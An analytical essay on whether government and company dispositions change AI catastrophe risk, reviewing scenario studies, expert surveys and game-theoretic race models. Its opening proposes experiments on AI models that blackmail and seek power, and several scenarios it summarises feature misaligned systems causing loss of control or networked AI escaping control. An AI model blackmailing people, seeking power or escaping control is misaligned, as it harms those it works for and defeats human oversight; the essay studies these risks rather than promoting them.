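How society behaves could still matter after AI systems are trained. Sornette and colleagues argue that even an obedient system will do harm in a market that rewards exploitation, so they put more hope in limiting deployment and the concentration of power than in moral training. AI Frontiers adds that people and AI systems may compete for resources. If so, how each treats the other will depend on what it expects in return.

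A better experiment would put people and models through the same scenarios and vary how much leverage they had. If models blackmailed about as often as people and responded similarly to leverage, that would support Sornette and colleagues. If models blackmailed much more than people, but stopped after developers changed only the training text about AI, stories would be the more likely source of the behavior. Researchers could then train both the original and the changed models by trial and error on long, difficult tasks where power was useful. If both came to seek power equally, changing the text would only have delayed power-seeking.

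## How scenario studies represent social conditions

Researchers can train two copies of an AI model on different documents and compare how they behave, but they can't compare two copies of the world, one with trusting governments and one with hostile ones. People who want to know how much such conditions matter often write scenarios instead, which describe ways the future could go. Because the writers decide what happens, a scenario can't test their beliefs as an experiment could. It can still show which social conditions they think would change the outcome and which they take for granted.

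### Building scenarios from combinations

Morphological analysis is a way to build scenarios without relying on one person's imagination. An analyst lists the factors that could shape the future, gives each a few possible states, lists every combination of those states, and discards the inconsistent ones. Suppose the factors are whether AI improves slowly or quickly, whether rivals cooperate or race, and whether they have a working treaty against racing. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Two of them include both a race and a working treaty against it, so six remain.

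Kilian and two colleagues applied a version of this method in 2022. All three worked at the National Intelligence University, which teaches American intelligence officers.

1. They chose 14 factors, which they called dimensions. Some were technical, such as how suddenly AI would improve (its "takeoff"). Others were social, such as how rivals would compete and how strong international governance would be.
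2. They gave each dimension three or four possible conditions. For competition, which they called race dynamics, the conditions were cooperation, isolation, monopolisation and an arms race. Four dimensions had four conditions and ten had three, so there were 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations.
3. They asked researchers, risk analysts and members of AI safety forums to rate how likely each condition was and how much impact it would have on security and stability. They received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many people found harder to judge.
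4. They paired each condition with every other and averaged the ratings. Artificial general intelligence had an impact of 0.74 and a competitive takeoff had 0.50, for example, so the pair scored 0.62.
5. They checked the pairs for consistency, removed those that were contradictory or redundant, and kept 1,120.
6. They sorted these pairs into four groups with an algorithm called k-means. It starts with a guess at the centre of each group, assigns every pair to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pairs, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The analyst decides how many groups there will be.
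7. They matched each condition to one of the groups and wrote a story about each group.

The framework could describe 15 million combinations of conditions, each a possible future, but nobody assessed them one by one. The stories came from a much smaller set of scored pairs. That set probably contained some repeats, because the 46 conditions in the study's results can form only 1,035 different pairs.

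In the mildest scenario, *Balancing Act*, countries turn inward and advanced AI takes more than 40 years to arrive. In *Accelerating Change*, giant companies gain power faster than institutions can adapt. *Shadow Intelligent Networks* describes many modest AI systems that link up and become hard to control. *Emergence*, the most dangerous, combines an arms race with a sudden jump in capability outside the West within 20 years.

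None of these stories centres on cooperation. The story with the arms race is also the only one with a sudden jump, so comparing it with the others can't show how much of the danger comes from the race.

### What people thought of arms races in 2022

The ratings of individual conditions are more informative than the stories. Respondents rated cooperation as both the least likely form of race dynamics and, by a wide margin, the least dangerous.

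| Race dynamics | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Isolation | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Monopolisation | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Arms race | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The likelihoods add up to 2.16, so they can't be the probabilities of four mutually exclusive outcomes. Respondents rated each condition separately, and Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that some conditions could occur together.

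The gap between the highest and lowest impact in this table is 0.73, the widest for any of the 14 dimensions. The gap is 0.68 for takeoff (0.20 for a slow takeoff and 0.88 for a fast one), 0.67 for companies' safety standards, and only 0.42 for the capability of the AI itself. Taken at face value, the ratings suggest that how rivals treat one another matters about as much as how suddenly AI improves. With 42 respondents, the difference between 0.73 and 0.68 is too small to show that one matters more than the other.

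But the ratings don't show that cooperation would make the world safer. Someone who rates "cooperation" has to imagine the rest of the world too, and will probably imagine slow progress and sensible regulation. The low score may partly reflect those other conditions. The instructions may also have widened the gaps between scores, because Kilian and colleagues described the task as ranking the best, middle and worst options. A respondent who had no idea how much cooperation mattered could still recognise it as the best of the four.

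Averaging the ratings in pairs doesn't solve this problem. An arms race scores 0.87 with a fast takeoff and 0.53 with a slow one, while cooperation scores 0.505 and 0.165. Replacing the arms race with cooperation lowers the score by 0.365 in both cases, and would do so with any other condition. But people disagree about whether the effect of cooperation depends on other conditions. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares might think cooperation helps a great deal before anyone builds a superintelligence and hardly at all afterwards, which an average of two separate ratings can't represent.

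The clustering has a related weakness. K-means groups pairs with similar scores, so an arms race and a fast takeoff can end up in the same story because people consider both alarming, whether or not one would lead to the other. Kilian and colleagues also found two groups of correlated conditions. One contained an arms race, weak governance, falling safety standards and a fast takeoff, and the other contained cooperation, strong governance and a longer wait for advanced AI. The researchers suggest that a change in one condition could influence the others. That is plausible, but correlations between people's ratings are weak evidence for it, because they may only show that people expect bad things to go together.

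The survey is also dated. Its respondents thought advanced AI was most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years, which would have given governments decades to change how they treated one another.

### A larger survey of experts

In more recent work, experts still rank competition near the top of the dangers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. This lets them correct misunderstandings without deferring to whoever is most famous. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks for the next five years.

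The experts first assumed that governments and companies would take no extra measures against AI risks. On a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), they rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 on average. That tied for first place with dangerous capabilities, meaning AI systems able to do such things as design weapons or copy themselves. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 16.6% from competition (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) and 21.5% from dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%), so the intervals overlap.

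A catastrophe here means something like a million deaths, 100 billion dollars of financial losses, or comparable damage to institutions. A financial crash caused by careless competition could count as a catastrophe even if nearly everyone survived, so the 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance that a race ends in extinction.

Saeri and colleagues then asked for ratings in a world where people adopted pragmatic safety measures. The estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks, and competitive dynamics was not one of them. Since the estimates for all 24 risks stayed above 5%, the estimate for competition must have fallen from 16.6% to between 5% and 10%. This comparison addresses the question more directly than anything in the 2022 survey, because the same experts judged the same risk under two sets of conditions.

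Even so, it measures how much the experts trust safety measures, not how dispositions affect risk. The experts had to assume that somebody would adopt the measures, and in a race the hard part is getting competitors to adopt them. Concentration of power was among the five risks that stayed above 10%. That fits the worry that people who want power will remove safeguards that get in their way, though the experts may have had other reasons.

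Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The risks also overlap. The study's definition of competitive dynamics includes the rushed release of unsafe systems, so an expert who worried mainly about the systems themselves could give competition a high rating.

### Choosing which conditions to include

Analysts can also influence the answer before anyone rates anything, by choosing which conditions to vary. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began its 2025 scenarios with 25 factors and kept nine. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations:

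- Can AI agents reliably do ordinary office tasks?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times as fast?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to align systems too advanced for people to check?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is any developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Can the public download very powerful models?
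- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, agreed to binding limits on AI?

CFG wanted factors that policymakers could use and that didn't largely determine one another, so it dropped "upstream" factors, which matter mainly because they affect others on the list. One of these was public backlash, which CFG defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. CFG reasoned that backlash would mainly make a treaty more likely and further growth in AI less likely.

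This is a sensible way to shorten a list, but it hides the influence of dispositions. The nine questions cover whether a rivalry or a treaty exists, but not the fear, trust or ambition that produced it. Two worlds with the same treaty count as the same combination, even if a government means to keep the treaty in one world and is waiting for a chance to break it in the other.

CFG also discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. One rule removed the 128 of 512 combinations in which all-out rivalry between America and China began before AI could greatly speed up AI research, because CFG thought governments would not treat AI as such a high priority until then. People who worry about talk of a race have these scenarios in mind, where governments start racing out of fear before the technology gives them a reason to. Because the study excludes such scenarios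 at the start, it can't be evidence that technology has to come before rivalry, though CFG may be right that they are unlikely.

CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG sorted them by whether AI progresses fast or gradually and whether one developer dominates or several compete. It gave no probabilities because it wanted policymakers to think about every possibility.

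In CFG's first draft, state-backed competition over AI led to acute conflict. Reviewers objected that governments might act with more restraint, so CFG wrote a second ending in which the world stays divided for a long time without such a conflict. Both endings follow from the same arms race and involve similar technology, but differences in how states behave lead to war in one ending and a tense peace in the other.

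The arms race story also shares its early years with another scenario, *Diplomacy*. The two diverge in about 2027, when a state-backed project produces a leap in AI research in the arms race story, while a serious AI accident slows everyone down in *Diplomacy*. This comparison is less useful for judging dispositions, because the events differ as well as the governments' responses. A government that negotiates after an accident might have raced if its own project had succeeded.

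### One decision with two endings

Some scenario writers tell one long, detailed story instead of working through combinations of conditions. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The scenario draws on trends, expert feedback and wargames, according to a summary reposted by Manuel on the Effective Altruism Forum. In it, an American company uses AI to speed up its own research, with a Chinese rival close behind. When signs appear that the American company's newest system is misaligned, a small group of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

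The story has two endings, depending on that decision. If the officials carry on, competition leads to a catastrophic loss of control. If they slow down, coordinated action averts the immediate disaster, according to *AI Futures Project*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. But Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the first outcome as human extinction and the second as an irreversible concentration of power.

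A split like this has an advantage over a survey because the technology, the rivalry and the officials are the same until the decision, so any later differences come from the choice. In the earlier formula, slowing down reduces P(B), the probability that someone builds an unsafe superintelligence. But it also leaves a few people in charge of what they eventually build, which raises q₀, the probability of catastrophe from other causes.

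However, the same people wrote both endings. A reader who thinks alignment is easy would write a happier first ending, and one who thinks China would catch up during the pause would write a grimmer second one. The split also doesn't show how much the officials' dispositions matter, because the same officials make opposite choices in the two versions and the story doesn't indicate how often people like them would make each choice.

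### Plan A

On 9 July 2026 the group published a sequel about a better choice, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It has six authors, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In its announcement, the AI Futures Project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

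In the interview, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the deal has four principles. The governments gain time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself. They make AI research public, so everyone can see what companies are doing and what values they put into their systems. They let other companies and countries catch up, so no small group has a monopoly. And they keep the progress reversible, so that a collapse of the deal would not start an even faster race with all the computers built in the meantime.

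*A short summary of AI 2040* describes an odd result of the last principle, in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each country can move against the other's computers, and the owner would destroy them rather than let its rival take them. The authors plainly don't expect the two governments to become friendly.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's writing, explains that the scenario is a thought experiment which assumes America makes only good choices. Everyone else behaves as the authors would expect in reality, which includes trying to thwart America when they have a reason to.

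On that assumption, the authors think China would probably agree to the deal. China is behind, so an enforced tie would be better for it than losing, and its leaders also have reason to fear an AI they can't control. The United States would have to give up more because it has the lead. If this reasoning is correct, the deal depends much more on whether American leaders are willing to hold back than on China's goodwill.

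The deal also has to last long enough to achieve its purpose. Alexander points out that the main nuclear arms treaties between America and Russia lasted a few decades, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did much worse. He also reports an estimate that China could hide about 1.5% of its computing power, which would take more than ten years to give it a decisive advantage. The authors therefore prefer about a decade of controlled progress to Plan S, their name for a complete halt. They think even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and lead to another dangerous race.

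### The odds

The authors don't expect Plan A to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports individual authors' estimates of 3% to 15%. The higher range may cover more outcomes, since it includes deals that only resemble the plan.

Friedman also reports the project's estimate that the agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. A constant hazard rate of about 6.5% a year would produce that figure. At the same rate, the agreement would have a 27% chance of surviving for 20 years and a 4% chance of surviving for 50. This helps explain why the authors want to use the time quickly. But the rate might fall as inspectors gain experience, or rise as the AI that each side is giving up becomes more valuable.

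Kokotajlo's other estimates imply that the deal would greatly reduce the risk if it happened. He thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, but puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. If both estimates refer to the same risk, the deal would lower it by at least 35 percentage points. Given a 5% to 20% chance that the deal happens, the expected reduction is about 2 to 7 points.

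Kokotajlo believes that governments' conduct could change the risk by a lot, but he thinks the necessary change is unlikely and says that, all things considered, people will not solve the problems in time. Someone could accept all his estimates and still doubt that the risk depends on dispositions in a useful sense, because a change with a 5% chance may be more than real governments could manage in the time available. The possibility of change would be much harder to dismiss if the chance were 20%.

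### Does the plan assume what it needs?

Friedman's main objection is that a scenario meant to test a policy can't take the necessary political change as given. Two countries can share a fear and still have no bargain that both would accept. China would want access to American research and time to catch up, which the United States would probably refuse. China would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. Inspections can detect cheating but don't give either side a reason to stay in the agreement as their relative power changes.

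Friedman also thinks the authors treat disagreement as ignorance, because they expect China's leaders to change their minds once those leaders understand what superintelligence could do. He argues that the leaders might understand it fully and still prefer weaker AI that the Communist Party controls to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect. He also thinks the plan gives each country the other's strengths, with America suddenly able to command its industries and China suddenly able to open itself to auditors.

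A reader who commented on the group's announcement found a similar gap on the American side. The scenario seems to assume that by 2028 politicians will see AI as a race to superintelligence and make policy accordingly. The reader doubted that politicians reason this way, and thought a government alarmed about AI would be more likely to take over the AI companies, which is easier to explain to voters. The group expects strong opposition from the leading companies. But *A short summary of AI 2040* notes that they don't pursue this problem, because they assume that America acts in everyone's best interests.

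Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned who "China" refers to, since a deal that made ordinary Chinese people rich might reduce the power of the officials who have to sign it. Someone replied that those officials' alternative is to lose the AI race to America, which might cost them their power or even their lives. This reply is strong if the officials expect to lose, but much weaker if they see AI as just one more important economic and military technology, as another part of the exchange suggests.

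Another exchange under the AI Futures Project's announcement was about why countries would keep the treaty. One commenter argued that each country could always gain power by secretly building AI slightly stronger than the treaty allowed, and that if both feared AI more, they would agree on a lower limit and still break it. Another appealed directly to dispositions, replying that countries sometimes have honour and keep their commitments even when cheating would benefit them. The first commenter accepted that honour could affect whether a treaty holds, but pointed out that it is a different reason to comply than fear of AI. A scenario that relies on both should specify how much of each it needs.

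The plan could also fail without any hostility. In a short counter-scenario, a LessWrong reader imagined an Indian company that makes its AI a little smarter and publishes a vague account of how. American officials are busy with complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time they raise the matter, European and American companies have copied the method. Months pass before a busy president meets other leaders to discuss a worrying technical score, and they reach an agreement. The reader guessed that such a system could slow progress by a factor of two at most. Although nobody in this story wants power or distrusts a rival very much, the rules still erode through the same kind of drift that can affect companies.

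Kokotajlo and Alexander reply to the main objection by saying that they were recommending a course of action. Kokotajlo, quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says it is good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen. Alexander offers the plan as a minimum standard for politicians who propose something else. He also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real change happens in crises, when people adopt whatever plan is available.

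This is a good defence of writing the scenario, but it doesn't answer Friedman if someone uses the scenario as evidence that a deal is achievable. Assuming good conduct in America is a reasonable way to explore what it could accomplish, but can't show how likely it is. CFG left out public backlash because it comes too early in the chain of causes, and Plan A depends on public alarm producing a wise president. Both give the least attention to the step from what people want to what governments do.

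### What academic papers leave out

Academic papers have neglected social conditions too, according to a review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). They searched two large scholarly databases for work on AI and existential risk and found 233 entries, of which 81 remained after they removed duplicates and papers that didn't fit. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper to identify its assumptions about AI, probability and society.

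Bareis and colleagues conclude that the papers often make bold claims with little support and describe AI in human terms, for example by treating consciousness as the point at which it becomes dangerous. Few of the papers consider who owns the infrastructure, how powerful large technology companies are, what politicians do, or how people might change the outcome. The reviewers want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable result and more to how society uses and controls AI, since any later danger would have to develop from there.

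If the review is right, most of these 81 papers can't help settle how much dispositions matter, because a paper that never mentions companies or governments in effect holds them constant. Leaving them out isn't evidence that they are unimportant, but the review also doesn't show that including them would change the papers' conclusions.

In September 2024, the reviewers searched only peer-reviewed work, so they missed the books, blogs and think-tank reports where much of this debate takes place. The scenarios from CFG and the AI Futures Project came out later and do include governments and companies. The reviewers are also openly critical of research on existential risk, and other readers might judge some of the same assumptions more kindly.

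### Measuring the effect of dispositions

A better study would describe complete future scenarios and vary one condition at a time. Researchers could randomly assign each expert to read one of two one-page scenarios and estimate the probability of catastrophe. Both scenarios would have the same speed of progress, difficulty of alignment and gap between rivals, but governments would be more hostile in one. Each expert would see only one version, so they couldn't compare the two and simply rate the more cooperative one as safer.

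The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Probability of catastrophe | Cooperative governments | Hostile governments |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 5% | 15% |
| Sudden jump | 30% | 70% |

Here hostility adds 10 percentage points when progress is slow and 40 when it is sudden, so dispositions would matter most when technology is most dangerous. If the bottom row were 88% and 90% instead, experts would be judging that a sudden jump is nearly always fatal and that good relations come too late to help. The averages that Kilian and colleagues used would not show the difference between these two patterns.

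"Hostile" would also need a more exact meaning, so the descriptions should vary values, beliefs and institutions separately. If each of these had two levels, along with speed of progress and alignment difficulty, there would be 2⁵ = 32 versions. A panel as large as the Delphi study's could cover them if each expert read several. Some versions should include a treaty that a government secretly wants to break, and others two friendly governments with no treaty.

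Such a study would still measure opinion. Simulation games such as Intelligence Rising can get closer to behaviour by having people play the governments and companies, so the scenario's author no longer decides what everyone chooses.

Researchers could also ask experts for forecasts that can be checked fairly soon, such as whether a serious AI accident will lead to talks between America and China within a year, and whether that depends on who is in office. If forecasters who paid attention to leaders' dispositions consistently did better than those who considered only the technology and the state of the race, scenario writers would have good reason to make dispositions a variable. CFG's shorter list would be easier to defend if they did no better.

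## Does hostility between rivals raise the risk?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the hostility between rival AI developers as a variable called enmity and shows how the chance of disaster changes with it. Several later models of AI races build on this one.

### Enmity as a number

In the model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

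A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by a certain gap. The leader wants to take as many precautions as it can without being overtaken. Once it has chosen *s*, the trailing team can do one of two things:

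- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, so this is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It can overtake by cutting its own precautions. It has to make up the gap too, so its safety must be just below *s* − gap, and overtaking is worth about that much.

The trailing team therefore accepts defeat if

*s* − gap ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* ≤ gap / *e*

The leader's safety is then gap / *e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for any number of teams, using the gap between the best two. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

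| Gap between the teams | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.4 | *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

With a gap of 0.2, hostility determines whether disaster is probable or does not happen at all. With a gap of 0.02, it makes little difference, because even mildly hostile rivals will cut almost every precaution when a tiny advantage decides the race. The benefit of reducing hostility also depends on how high it is to begin with. With a gap of 0.2, reducing it from 1 to 0.8 lowers the risk by only 5 percentage points, but reducing it from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the risk by 50.

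These figures assume that the trailing team doesn't cut precautions when doing so can't help it win. If it dropped them all anyway, the leader would have to reduce its own safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster would be 80% however low enmity was. That would also be an equilibrium, since the trailing team would lose whatever it did. But it would be an odd equilibrium, because a team with *e* below 1 would rather lose to a careful leader than win without precautions, which would make disaster certain.

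The model also assumes that precautions work. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no developer can make superintelligence safe with present methods, *s* is close to 0 for everyone and enmity can't make the outcome much worse. Somebody always finishes the race in this model, so enmity can affect only how carefully the winner builds, not whether anyone builds.

### What enmity includes

The word "enmity" suggests ill will, but the number also depends on ambition and fear. If a team values its own safe victory at V, a rival's safe victory at R and a disaster at D, then

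*e* = (V − R) / (V − D)

Suppose V is 100, R is 60 and D is 0, so *e* is 0.4. With a gap of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 50%. This risk can change even if the team feels the same about its rival. If the team comes to see disaster as much worse, lowering D to −100, *e* falls to 0.2 and the risk disappears. If V, the prize for winning, rises to 300 instead, *e* rises to 0.8 and the risk to 75%.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe acknowledge in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that what they call enmity equally measures how desperate each side is to win, so a company can have high enmity without hating its rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to companies and suggests that they may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, either because being first brings only a modest advantage or because a disaster would damage the whole economy.

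This means people can reduce enmity without becoming friendlier. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries and merging projects, as well as building trust and agreeing on common aims. Suppose a team values its own victory at 100, its rival's at 20 and a disaster at 0, so *e* is 0.8. If a contract makes the winner give 30 to the loser, the team's own victory is worth 70 to it and its rival's is worth 50, so *e* falls to 0.29. With a gap of 0.2, that lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 30%. The contract lowers the risk only if the teams expect someone to enforce it after one of them has a very powerful AI.

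Roussel and colleagues use separate numbers for two parts of enmity. W is how much worse a safe defeat is than a safe victory, which includes hostility, and C is the cost of a catastrophe. On the scale used by Armstrong and colleagues, *e* is W / (1 + C). For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure what building superintelligence takes, the formulas imply three possibilities:

- If *e* is below about 0.10, a state pauses even if its rival races.
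- If *e* is between 0.10 and 0.39, it pauses if it expects its rival to pause.
- If *e* is above 0.39, it races whatever its rival does.

Hostility can decide whether trust matters. If W is 1, meaning the winner takes everything, a state will keep to a joint pause only if C is at least 1.6. If W is 0.7, a C of 0.8 is enough. If racing were riskier than the assumed 15%, states would be willing to pause at higher levels of hostility.

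### More teams and more information

Real developers may not know how far ahead or behind they are. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than cutting corners does, and the race is safer. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from their formulas.

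| Teams and enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity raises the risk in every column. Adding teams also raises it, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. If μ is 5 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

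In every case, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team has reason to gamble if it learns that it is weak, or to hurry if it is leading and learns that a rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that secrecy might sometimes help, but note that it can also make trust and agreements harder.

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that whether hostility between rivals raises the risk depends on how much luck there is in research. In the older model, the team with the higher score always wins. In their model, the weaker side sometimes wins, and a number called decisiveness measures how reliably the higher score wins. They write enmity as η, and it means the same as in the older model.

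For two states that don't know their own capability, the formula for safety is

*s* = μ / (2η × K), or 1 if that is more than 1

K is close to 1 in a very decisive race, which gives the older result, and falls towards 0 as luck matters more. Suppose η and μ are both 1. If the higher score always wins, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If there is enough luck that a lead of 0.2 wins only 69% of the time, K is about 0.66 and the chance of disaster falls to about 25%, because cutting corners gives a smaller advantage and so is less tempting. Higher enmity lowers safety in both cases, but with this much luck the two states start cutting corners only when η exceeds 0.75, compared with 0.5 in the fully decisive race.

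Luck also changes how information about rivals' capabilities affects risk. States that learn one another's capabilities may relax if they are far apart or rush if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that relaxation has the larger effect unless luck has very little influence on who wins, so making capabilities public is usually safer than having each state know only its own. They expect luck to matter less when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and more when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Publishing capabilities could therefore be riskier if superintelligence needs only larger versions of today's systems than if it needs a new discovery.

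Mistakes about a rival can have the same effect as hostility. Albert Einstein had good reason to be hostile to Nazi Germany, but he overestimated its progress toward an atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote his later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

### When states spend safety on speed

Stafford and colleagues model two states that can wait while they learn, whereas teams in Armstrong's model choose their precautions once. Each state's knowledge rises at random through three levels, and at the top level the technology is safe. Before then, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, at the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is between 0 and 1, but both get −1 if there is a disaster.

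Suppose both states are at the second level. If they wait, each is equally likely to win eventually, so waiting is worth −*e*/2. If one of them tries the weaker version, let *w* be the chance that this ends the race, through victory or disaster, and *d* the chance of disaster alone. Trying it once changes that state's expected payoff by

*w* × *e*/2 − *d*

A rival takes the risk if *e* is more than 2*d* / *w*. If *d* is 1% and *w* is 12%, the threshold is about 0.17. Below that, both rivals can wait until the technology is safe, and the risk is zero.

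Stafford and colleagues find that, in the safest equilibrium, risk never falls as enmity rises. They illustrate this with an American weapons project. Russia might cut corners to catch up, but Britain probably would not, because it could accept an American success. Most other factors can either raise or lower the risk.

Hostility between rivals changes how the size of the lead affects the risk. When enmity is moderate, close races are more dangerous than lopsided ones, because a state that is behind prefers to wait until it has caught up. But when enmity is high and the lagging state has a reasonable chance of winning with inferior technology, it gambles on deploying that technology. Letting it catch up can then make the race safer, because it could deploy equally powerful technology with less risk.

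Safety research can also increase the total risk. In one example, *e* is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If using the most powerful available version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, neither state uses it before someone has fully mastered the technology. If researchers cut that chance to 16%, both states use it at every stage to move faster, and the total risk rises. Further safety improvements then reduce the total risk, because both states are already using the most powerful version.

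Hostile states are more likely to use a dangerous technology whether or not it becomes safer, so safety improvements help them more reliably. States on better terms may be holding back only because the technology is too dangerous, and a small safety improvement could lead them to use it. This complicates the case for sharing safety research as a substitute for trust. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can make a technology much safer.

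### Racing without hostility

Rivals can also race without being hostile to each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The abstract describes risk as varying with the number of firms, their resources and the size of the market, and mentions no parameter for hostility. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

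Above a certain market size, firms race even though they would expect to be better off if nobody built AGI. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose a safe victory is worth 10 to a firm, a rival's safe victory is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −100. If the rival races alone, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, so staying out is worth −20. If the firm joins, the chance rises to 23%, and the firm wins half of the races that end safely. Joining is then worth −23 + 0.5 × 0.77 × 10, or about −19, so the firm joins even though it would prefer that nobody raced.

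In this example, which uses invented numbers, the firm's enmity is only 10 / 110, or about 0.09. A firm with low enmity may still join if it expects a rival to go ahead anyway. This firm would have stayed out if joining had raised the chance of catastrophe to 24%, so its decision depends on how much extra danger it thinks it would add.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from committing to slower, safer development if its competitors believe the commitment, because they then slow down too. Goodwill could make the commitment more believable, but so could a contract or a regulator. The paper is good evidence that market structure could produce a race by itself, but its model leaves out hostility, so it doesn't show that hostility is unimportant.

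### What the models leave out

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, point out that developers make a single, permanent decision in the models of both Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Real developers can watch their rivals and change their decisions, and continuous-time and evolutionary models allow for this. One-shot models therefore leave out promises, retaliation and the slow growth of trust, and probably exaggerate the danger where cheating is easy to detect.

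The models by Armstrong, Stafford and Emery-Xu and their colleagues also give every side the same enmity. This hides the fact that in the two-team race only the trailing team's enmity matters, because that team's willingness to cut corners limits how safe the leader can be. If the leader has an enmity of 0.2, the trailing team has 1 and the gap is 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80%. Swapping the two enmities reduces it to zero. A leader's goodwill therefore can't make the race safe, though the leader may be able to make defeat less frightening for the trailing team.

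States also don't have a single attitude. Roussel and colleagues note that a government may choose policies that help it win the next election even when those policies harm the country in the long run. Suppose the trailing state is equally likely to have a government with an enmity of 0.2 or 0.8. With a gap of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 0% under the first government and 75% under the second, which averages 37.5%. Using the average enmity of 0.5 would give 60%. An analyst would need to know who is likely to be in charge, as well as how hostile the country is on average.

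The largest gap is that nobody has measured *e* for a real company or government. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows how hard it is to infer such numbers from behaviour. Its model divides the pressure to race into competition for a commercial prize and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger it creates. In the main example, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting how much of their computing they spend on capability research, they would take 69 months, with a 4% chance of catastrophe.

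Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to the contest. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies in the model would use half their computing for capability research, and says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%. Companies could also move at the same speed because they underestimate the danger.

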